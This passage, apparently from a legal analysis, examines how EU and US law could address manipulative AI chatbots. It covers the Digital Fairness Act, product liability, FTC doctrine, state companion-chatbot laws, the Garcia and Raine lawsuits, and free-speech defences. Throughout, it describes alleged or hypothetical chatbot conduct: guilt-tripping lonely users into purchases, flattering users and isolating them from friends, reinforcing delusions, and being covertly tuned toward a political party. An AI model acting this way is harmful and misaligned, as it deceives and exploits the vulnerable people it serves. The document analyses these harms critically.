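Other critics want the law to address why companies build these features. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that businesses that depend on engagement predictably produce manipulative and addictive design. Goutbeek, in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, makes the same point about assistants that depend on advertising, and adds that the risks are harder to detect there than on social media. Researchers can see an advertisement in a feed, but a slanted answer may appear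 only once, in a private conversation. The proposal's rules for AI shopping agents partly address this concern. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that they include a duty to inform consumers, meant to keep the agents from becoming "double agents". The rules might not cover an assistant that only gives advice.

Businesses, by contrast, complain that the rules are too vague to follow. The law firm Goodwin (2025) noted before the proposal that EU laws describe dark patterns with various verbs, including "coerce", "deceive", "manipulate" and "subvert", so a games company may face several conflicting definitions. Vagueness can also hurt users. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a study by the European consumers' organisation with Sciences Po, found that the AI Act's ban is of limited use against AI companions because it is unclear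 which practices it covers.

A blacklist is easier for both sides to apply, and the Commission could add new patterns to it without a new law from Parliament. But half of the ten patterns in the leaked draft concern prices, stock levels, default settings or cancellation. An equally precise rule about what a chatbot may say to a lonely person is much harder to write.

Under the proposal, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for large cross-border infringements. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, though Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, cite a timetable under which the rules might not be fully binding until 2030. Existing EU laws on digital services would take precedence where they overlap with the rules.

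### Harm from defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly covers software. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. A chatbot already on sale can also come under the directive, because a substantial modification, including one made by an update, counts as putting a new product on the market.

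The directive covers death, physical injury, damage to property, loss of personal data files and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the man in THE PURCHASE has no claim under it unless the app also made him ill. The voter in THE BELIEF has no claim either, because the voter has no illness or damaged property.

The user in THE HABIT has a claim only if he is diagnosed with a depressive illness caused by the chats; isolation and unhappiness are not enough. He could then argue that a product that learns to keep people from their friends is not as safe as they are entitled to expect. He would not have to prove that the company was careless or that anyone intended the effect.

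The directive would also help him prove his case. Once he had made a plausible case, a court could order the company to disclose relevant records, and if the company refused, the court would presume the product defective. Where technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court could also presume a defect or a causal link that he had shown to be likely. These presumptions resemble the rule that shifts the burden of proof when a company cannot produce its records, but only people whose injury a doctor can certify can use them.

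### Substantial injury in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. By statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The Federal Trade Commission explained what counts as a substantial injury in a 1980 policy statement. It is usually a loss of money or a risk to health or safety, though a small loss to each of many people can qualify. Emotional harm ordinarily does not qualify. The statement also describes unfair sellers as creating or exploiting "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". This comes close to a definition of manipulation, but the statement uses the obstacle to explain why consumers cannot avoid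 an injury and does not treat it as an injury in itself.

THE PURCHASE could meet the test, since the user lost $4,000. The company would argue that he could have avoided the loss by closing the app, and that the extras gave him something he valued. In 2022 the video game company Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million to settle allegations that its confusing buttons had led *Fortnite* players to buy things they did not want. The FTC had an easier argument in that case because many players had not meant to buy anything. The man in THE PURCHASE knew he was paying, so the FTC would have to persuade a court that pressure on a lonely person can make a deliberate purchase unavoidable.

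Lost time can count as an injury, but the existing authority is of limited help in THE HABIT. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a company's website let fraudsters create cheques on other people's bank accounts. A federal appeals court found substantial injury even to victims whose banks had refunded them, partly because getting their money back took time and trouble. The user in THE HABIT, by contrast, spent his 300 hours on something he kept choosing to open.

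For THE BELIEF, the FTC could allege deception, which does not require proof of substantial injury. It would have to show that the operator misled reasonable users about something likely to affect their choices about the product. Many people would stop using an assistant if they learned that its operator had secretly tuned it to favour a political party. But the FTC would aim to stop the misleading conduct, and the FTC Act gives individuals such as the voter no right to sue. State consumer laws often do, but many require a financial loss. California's unfair competition law, for instance, requires a private claimant to have lost money or property.

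### A thousand dollars per violation

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, applies specifically to companion chatbots. It defines them as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots and some video game characters.

Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. They must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring at-risk users to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours during a continuing conversation to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

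Under SB 243, a person can sue if they suffer an "injury in fact" from a violation. They can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees, and can ask the court to order the operator to comply. Unlike the general law on unfair competition, SB 243 does not say that the claimant must have lost money, so a court might accept distress as an injury. But "injury in fact" comes from the federal law of standing, and judges could interpret it as strictly as federal courts do.

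SB 243 provides the fixed sum that the courts in *Shaw* found so hard to justify, but not for manipulation. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed those provisions before passing it. The man in THE PURCHASE is an adult who knows that he is talking to software, so an app does not violate SB 243 merely by begging him to stay. The same applies to the user in THE HABIT.

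The result could be very different if the user in THE HABIT were 15 and the company knew it. Suppose his 300 hours came in 50 six-hour sittings, and the app never reminded him to take a break. It would have missed at least one reminder in each sitting. He could claim $50,000 if each sitting counts as a violation, or $1,000 if the missing feature counts as a single violation. The law has no rule for counting violations and no cap on the total. He would also have to show that the missing reminders caused his injury, which the company would dispute by pointing out how easily teenagers dismiss such messages.

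Since 2019, it has been illegal in California to use a bot to influence someone's vote or purchase by deceiving them about whether it is a bot. The voter in THE BELIEF already knew she was using an AI system. A disclosure that the assistant is artificial would satisfy this law without telling her whose side it was on, which she did not know.

New York also regulates companion apps, but leaves enforcement to its attorney general. In 2026 Oregon and Washington passed laws that allow private lawsuits and take effect in January 2027. Oregon, like California, sets the minimum award at $1,000 per violation. Washington's House Bill 2225 comes much closer to a ban on emotional manipulation. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor, such as simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, or presenting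 purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship.

These examples describe THE PURCHASE almost exactly, except that its user is an adult. A teenager in his position could sue under Washington's general consumer protection law, which requires an injury to "business or property". The $4,000 would qualify. If the same messages had kept a teenager online for 300 hours but he had spent nothing, he could lose for lack of such an injury, even after proving that the company had used a forbidden technique.

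## Chatbot lawsuits and the free-speech defence

People who say that a chatbot harmed them have mostly sued under older law, such as product liability, negligence and general consumer protection statutes. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States. Many claimants describe manipulation at length, but a company's conduct is separate from the injury for which it might have to pay. For example, a family may allege that a chatbot flattered their son and drew him away from his friends, but seek damages for his death. These accounts are allegations until a court or jury accepts them.

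### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, used Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it and fell in love with a chatbot based on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, where she says the underlying model originated. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbots whose memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". She accuses the company of exploiting her son's attachment, but the main injury in the lawsuit was his death.

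In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was deciding a motion to dismiss. At that stage, The Dispatch explains, a court asks whether the claimant could win if her allegations were true, so the ruling made no findings about what the app had done.

Garcia's product-liability claims depended on Character.AI being a product, but did not require proof that the company had been careless. Judge Conway accepted that courts do not generally treat words or ideas as products. She treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her explanation that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

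In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman calls the line between the app and its contents illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. This objection is weak against a missing age check, which an engineer can describe without quoting any messages. It is much stronger in THE PURCHASE, where the alleged defect would be that the app pleads with lonely people to stay.

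Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. The judge did not consider the company's conduct outrageous, and said it was in any case directed at her son rather than at her. This is discouraging for the man in THE PURCHASE, whose facts are much milder. A claim for deceptive practices survived, partly because some characters insisted they were real people and others had labels such as "Therapist". That claim concerns false statements, so it would not help someone a chatbot had manipulated without lying.

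Garcia's claim for unjust enrichment came closest to treating manipulation as enough on its own. Unjust enrichment makes a defendant give up a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. Garcia alleged that the company had collected subscription fees and her son's personal data, and used the data to hold his attention and collect more. Judge Conway would not say at that stage that access to the app was an adequate return. The user in THE HABIT could make the same argument about 300 hours of conversation without proving that he became ill.

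Goldman objects that virtually every business keeps customer data and uses it to encourage repeat business. If that were unjust enrichment, a supermarket's loyalty card would be too. A court could avoid this result by limiting the claim to companies that use the data to exploit a known weakness, but it would then have to define exploitation.

The parties notified the court in January 2026 that they had settled. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that, because of the settlement, no appeal court has reviewed the judge's treatment of speech. The case shows that such claims can survive a first challenge, but not that any would have succeeded at trial.

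### Private suits against OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from his loved ones when he talked about his mental health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It answered that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

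The alleged isolation resembles THE HABIT, where the user also drifted away from the people around him. If Adam Raine had lived and stayed well, his parents could still have alleged isolation, but they would not have had most of their legal claims.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Papers filed in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), in the Superior Court of California, summarise all eight. The suits concern GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update that it later withdrew. The claimants say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependence. They point to its memory of intimate details, displays of human-like empathy, flattery, tendency to keep conversations going, and round-the-clock availability that could replace human relationships.

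Five of the eight suits are about deaths. The claimants in the other three are alive and allege what their lawyers call "AI-related delusional disorder". Two of them also allege suicidal thoughts, while the third, Allan Brooks, alleges only the disorder. His case is the closest of the eight to a claim for psychological influence, but it still depends on an illness. Psychiatrists have long recognised delusional disorder, but the term "AI-related" assumes a cause that is disputed. If a jury decided that Brooks had never been ill, his remaining complaint would be much like the one in THE HABIT.

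All eight claimants also allege unfair business practices, but the California statute requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. A subscription fee might satisfy that requirement, though the claimant would not be compensated for having their mind changed.

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of twelve ChatGPT suits, including these eight, and paused challenges to the pleadings until a judge could take charge of the suits. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. The order did not decide whether any claim was valid.

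Other claimants say a chatbot's influence on one person led to someone else being harmed. Emily Lyons is suing over a murder and suicide, alleging that OpenAI designed its AI to delude a mentally unwell man into violence. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge let the suit continue alongside a similar state case, another procedural decision.

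In April 2026 a California judge went further and temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked. His former girlfriend had alleged that ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her and that he was using it to harass her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The court acted to prevent further harm, but its order protected her from a threat and did not treat ChatGPT's influence on him as a wrong.

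The suits filed in October 2026 follow the same pattern. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation, announced claims over the death of a 15-year-old and mental-health harms to two other people. A proposed class action filed the same week on behalf of a mother and her two children does not depend on illness. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes it as a case about how OpenAI acquired children's data, which is an injury to privacy rather than judgment.

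### Suits by the states

A state attorney general can often seek penalties and court orders without proving what any individual lost, so attorneys general may be the most likely to bring the first case based on manipulation alone.

Kentucky's January 2026 suit against Character Technologies came close to treating manipulation itself as the injury. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes it as the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. The Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026) quotes the attorney general's allegation that the chatbot exploits children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones, which is a fairly exact description of manipulation through a weakness in judgment. But the state also alleges that the product led children to harm themselves, and it adds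 data-protection claims over missing age checks and parental consent. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI* reports that the state seeks money and changes to the company's practices.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In its 83-page complaint, the state calls ChatGPT dangerous and blames it for suicides and for contributing to mass shootings (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to be a model for other claimants.

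On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. The suits came after Meta settled claims over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust. They say it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI responds that it has built protections for younger users that many competitors lack.

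According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main legal charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The main charge is not undue influence, although that law was made for cases in which a company wins trust and then abuses it. The states use the chatbot's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also list harm to critical thinking, alongside physical dangers and poor tax advice. This is as close as any of these suits comes to describing an injury to judgment itself.

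| Suit | Alleged manipulation | Main injury or breach | What the claimant wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garcia | Exploiting a boy's attachment to a character | His death | Damages |
| Raine | Isolating a boy from his family | His death | Damages |
| Brooks | Fostering dependence and affirming false beliefs | Delusional disorder | Damages |
| Kentucky | Passing off artificial friends as real ones | Self-harm by children, unfair practices, misuse of data | Court orders and money |
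| Florida | Influencing users towards suicide and violence | Deaths, deceptive practices | Penalties |
| Eight states | Winning trust through flattery and imitated emotion | False claims of safety, harm to users | Court orders, penalties and damages |

None of these claimants seeks money for manipulation alone. The states' choice is understandable, because a court can compare a company's promise of safety with its own test results, but there is no agreed test for manipulation. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want the courts to restrict self-improving AI models, which has even less to do with how a chatbot influences its users.

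Kentucky has gone further against TikTok. LEX 18's *Judge clears way for Kentucky AG's TikTok lawsuit to proceed* reports that a judge refused to dismiss the state's claim that TikTok designed its platform to exploit developmental vulnerabilities in young users. If the state proves this, a court will have to decide how much the exploitation matters apart from its results. But the suit also includes claims about child sexual abuse material and misleading safety statements, so the court could decide it on narrower grounds.

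### Why product liability needs an illness

In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Gordon-Tapiero argues that product liability is the right framework for companion apps. A company that designs an app to maximise engagement and encourage dependence has arguably designed it defectively. If the company knows that the app harms vulnerable people, it should at least warn them. Courts could develop the standards case by case, and users would keep the benefits of the apps.

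The approach suits THE HABIT because it does not require intent. In many states the user would have to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues helps show this, since one of the six companion apps used none of the manipulative tactics when users left.

Product liability would probably not cover the $4,000 loss in THE PURCHASE, however badly the company had designed the app, because the loss is purely financial. Product liability developed for people injured by bottles, cars and machines, and courts leave cases where a product merely fails to work as the buyer expected to contract law. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), defective turbines had damaged only themselves, and the US Supreme Court refused a product-liability claim for the repairs and lost income. The Court said that contract law would otherwise "drown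 in a sea of tort". Most states have similar rules.

American negligence law also limits claims for distress without illness, and calling the chatbot a product does not usually remove those limits. Lawyers therefore look for clients with a death in the family or a diagnosis. Gordon-Tapiero counts manipulation and emotional dependence among the harms of companion apps, alongside addiction. Courts would have to expand what counts as harm, as well as what counts as a product, for those harms to support a damages claim on their own.

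A duty to warn might have more practical value for some people. In *Garcia*, the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. But a warning might not influence the man in THE PURCHASE. The voter in THE BELIEF might well act on a warning, but has suffered no injury for which a product manufacturer would have to pay.

### Are a chatbot's words protected speech?

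The First Amendment stops American governments from restricting free speech, and it also limits private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages for speech is using the power of the state. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), protesters picketed near a marine's funeral with hateful signs, and his father won damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court overturned the award because the signs dealt with public issues and so were protected, even though the father's suffering was real.

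Chatbot companies have begun to use the same defence. In *Garcia*, they argued that users have a right to receive what a chatbot produces. Judge Conway let them rely on that right, but she said they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and declined to decide the question at that stage. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, an account of the case by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises her analysis as cursory and says that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. In another case, a widow is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

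The legal scholar Peter Salib makes the most direct argument against protection in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). In his view, speech needs a speaker with rights, and a language model has no rights. The developer does not speak through the model either, because it builds the model to say almost anything, including things that nobody at the company has thought of or would endorse. Salib compares the model to a child, whose words do not express her parents' opinions. He would still protect chatbot output as a tool that helps people speak and learn, but less strongly than speech itself.

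Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, starts from the listener's rights instead. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a federal law required a man to return a postcard requesting a Chinese communist magazine before the post office would deliver it. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened his right to read what he wanted, rather than any right of the magazine's foreign publishers. Barthold argues that if Americans may receive propaganda from an adversary, they may receive information from a chatbot.

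Barthold also argues that AI companies have rights of their own, as editors. They choose the training data, the training goals and the limits on what a model may produce. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a social media company engages in expression when it decides what to show in its feed. Barthold sees no reason to require a human choice behind every sentence. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, but his paintings are still protected. When Google's image generator produced Asian Vikings and black Nazis in 2024, the public blamed Google for the choices behind them.

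Salib's argument works best where nobody chose the message, as in THE HABIT, where the company wanted longer chats and did not care what the chatbot said to get them. His comparison with a child fits THE BELIEF badly because the operator tuned the assistant to promote a particular party, much as a newspaper owner might tell an editor whom to support. The operator's free-speech claim is stronger there because it chose the slant deliberately, though that choice also makes its conduct seem most manipulative.

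Companies may hesitate to say that a chatbot's words are their own. Goldman suspects that the defendants in *Garcia* relied on listeners' rights partly to avoid being treated as publishers, who can be liable for defamation. In May 2025, the Georgia judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* applied ordinary defamation law to a false story that ChatGPT had produced about a radio host, although OpenAI won. Google failed to have another such case dismissed in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The First Amendment has long allowed some defamation claims, which require a false statement about someone, but it has no established exception for manipulation.

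### A harm to the listener

The government can regulate even protected speech if it has a good enough reason and a narrow enough rule. Some free-speech scholars argue that preventing manipulation is such a reason, because manipulation harms listeners in a way that lies and coercion do not. Someone who gives in to a threat knows that she had no real choice, and someone who believes a lie can change her mind when she learns the truth. A manipulator may make no threats and say nothing false, so the listener may not realize that anything is wrong. More speech, the usual remedy for bad speech, is not much use to her then.

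The same scholars suggest that some manipulative practices may not be speech at all. Collecting data about a user's fears and designing a confusing button are conduct, and a law against them need not restrict what a company says. Barthold distrusts this argument. He observes that both the left and the right describe speech as conduct when they want to control it, and that the Supreme Court has rejected both sides' versions. In his view, the suicide cases amount to a complaint that "a person saw speech and was influenced by it". That description doesn't cover the lack of age checks in *Garcia*, but it would fit a lawsuit over manipulation alone fairly well.

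The experiments on persuasion help both sides. Most shoppers in the study by Salvi and colleagues did not notice that a chatbot was steering them, which supports the idea that manipulation is a distinct harm. But AI systems seem to change political opinions mainly by giving voters facts, which is among the speech the First Amendment protects most strongly.

In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a rule against pressuring vulnerable listeners. A lawyer had asked to represent an 18-year-old while she lay in traction in hospital after a car accident. The Court let the state discipline him without proof that he had harmed her, because a lawyer who seeks business face to face from an injured person can easily overwhelm that person's judgment. But in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), it struck down a ban on accountants approaching business clients in person, because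 experienced executives can resist such pressure and the state had no evidence that these approaches caused harm.

The two cases suggest that a state can protect people's judgment from a sales pitch if it shows that those people are vulnerable and the pitch is dangerous. In *Ohralik*, however, the state was disciplining a licensed professional, not awarding damages to a customer.

### Rules about design and rules about viewpoint

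American courts are most suspicious of laws that favour one opinion over another, so a rule against manipulation is safer from a First Amendment challenge if officials can enforce it without judging the message. In Minnesota's case against TikTok, the judge said the state was objecting to "how the app's features are designed to facilitate known harm" and not to specific content. The court rejected TikTok's First Amendment argument on that basis, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026).

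Other judges have been less receptive. Goldman cites an Illinois ruling on the game platform Roblox. The court held that "addictive" seemed to be another word for engaging, and that First Amendment protections "do not disappear simply because expression is impactful". Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* cautions that courts may treat language models differently from social media, and that the law will remain unsettled until appeal courts address the constitutional questions.

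The difference between design and viewpoint is a matter of degree, as some possible rules for chatbots show.

| Possible rule | What an official would have to examine | Constitutional risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer nothing for sale for ten minutes after a user says goodbye | Timing | Low |
| Label recommendations that a sponsor has paid for | Payments | Low |
| Do not use guilt or fear to sell to a departing user | The emotional content of a sales message | Moderate |
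| Tell users if the operator has tuned the assistant to favour a party | Instructions and training | Moderate to high |
| Treat all parties equally | Political content | Very high |

The first two rules mainly regulate commerce. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state can require advertisers to include plain factual information that keeps customers from being misled. A sponsorship label is information of this kind. A rule that kept paid recommendations out of ordinary conversation would probably work better than a label, but it would restrict more speech and so be harder to defend.

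These rules make THE PURCHASE the easiest of the three cases. The company wanted the user's money, it appealed to a weakness it had designed the app to find, and it did so when he was trying to leave. A state could rely on *Ohralik* without taking a position on any public question. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court protected lies about military honours, but the main opinion noted that governments can still punish false claims made to obtain money. If the app falsely said it would suffer without him, a fraud claim would fit that principle.

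The company would reply that a companion is a work of fiction. Barthold compares language models to video games, which the First Amendment fully protects, and a character in a game can beg the player not to leave. A court could answer that the man is free to enjoy a sad story, and that the state is regulating only the sale that interrupts it. That answer would protect his $4,000, but it would not support a ban on sad goodbyes when the app isn't selling anything.

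Habit-forming chatbots are a harder case because there may be no sale. Lawmakers could require break reminders or limit training for engagement without favouring any opinion. A lawsuit for damages raises more problems, since the user would have to show which conversations kept him online, and a jury would then have to decide whether a company should pay because its chatbot was too interesting. A user who never asked for the conversation to stop would find it especially hard to distinguish his case from that of someone who couldn't stop reading a novel.

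THE BELIEF is the hardest case because political speech receives the strongest protection, the voter lost no money, and the operator intended the message. Newspapers also choose their facts to favour a party, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made them print replies from candidates they had attacked. If a jury could award damages for a chatbot's political slant, it might well be more lenient when it agreed with the slant.

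A government could abuse the same power. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered that language models used by federal agencies be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. Barthold thinks this may be lawful for the government's own purchases but would plainly be unconstitutional if applied to everyone's chatbots. Officials who disliked a model's answers could call them manipulative as easily as biased.

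The voter can use the argument about listeners' rights in her own favour. Corliss Lamont knew he was asking for communist propaganda, but nobody told her that the operator had tuned her assistant. Barthold wants readers to weigh ideas and make up their own minds, which the voter could have done better if she had known about the tuning. This is a good argument for disclosure, because it gives voters more information without removing any.

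But forcing a company to announce its political leanings is a greater intrusion than making it label an advertisement, and newspapers don't have to announce theirs. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold a requirement to disclose who is responsible for certain election advertisements. A disclosure rule would therefore be easier to defend if a party had paid for the tuning than if the operator had acted out of conviction.

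The voter's safest claim is one that doesn't involve political influence. If the operator had advertised the assistant as impartial, she could sue over a false statement about a product, and the court would only have to compare the advertisement with the hidden instructions. She might recover her subscription fees. She would not have even this claim if the operator had made no promise of impartiality.
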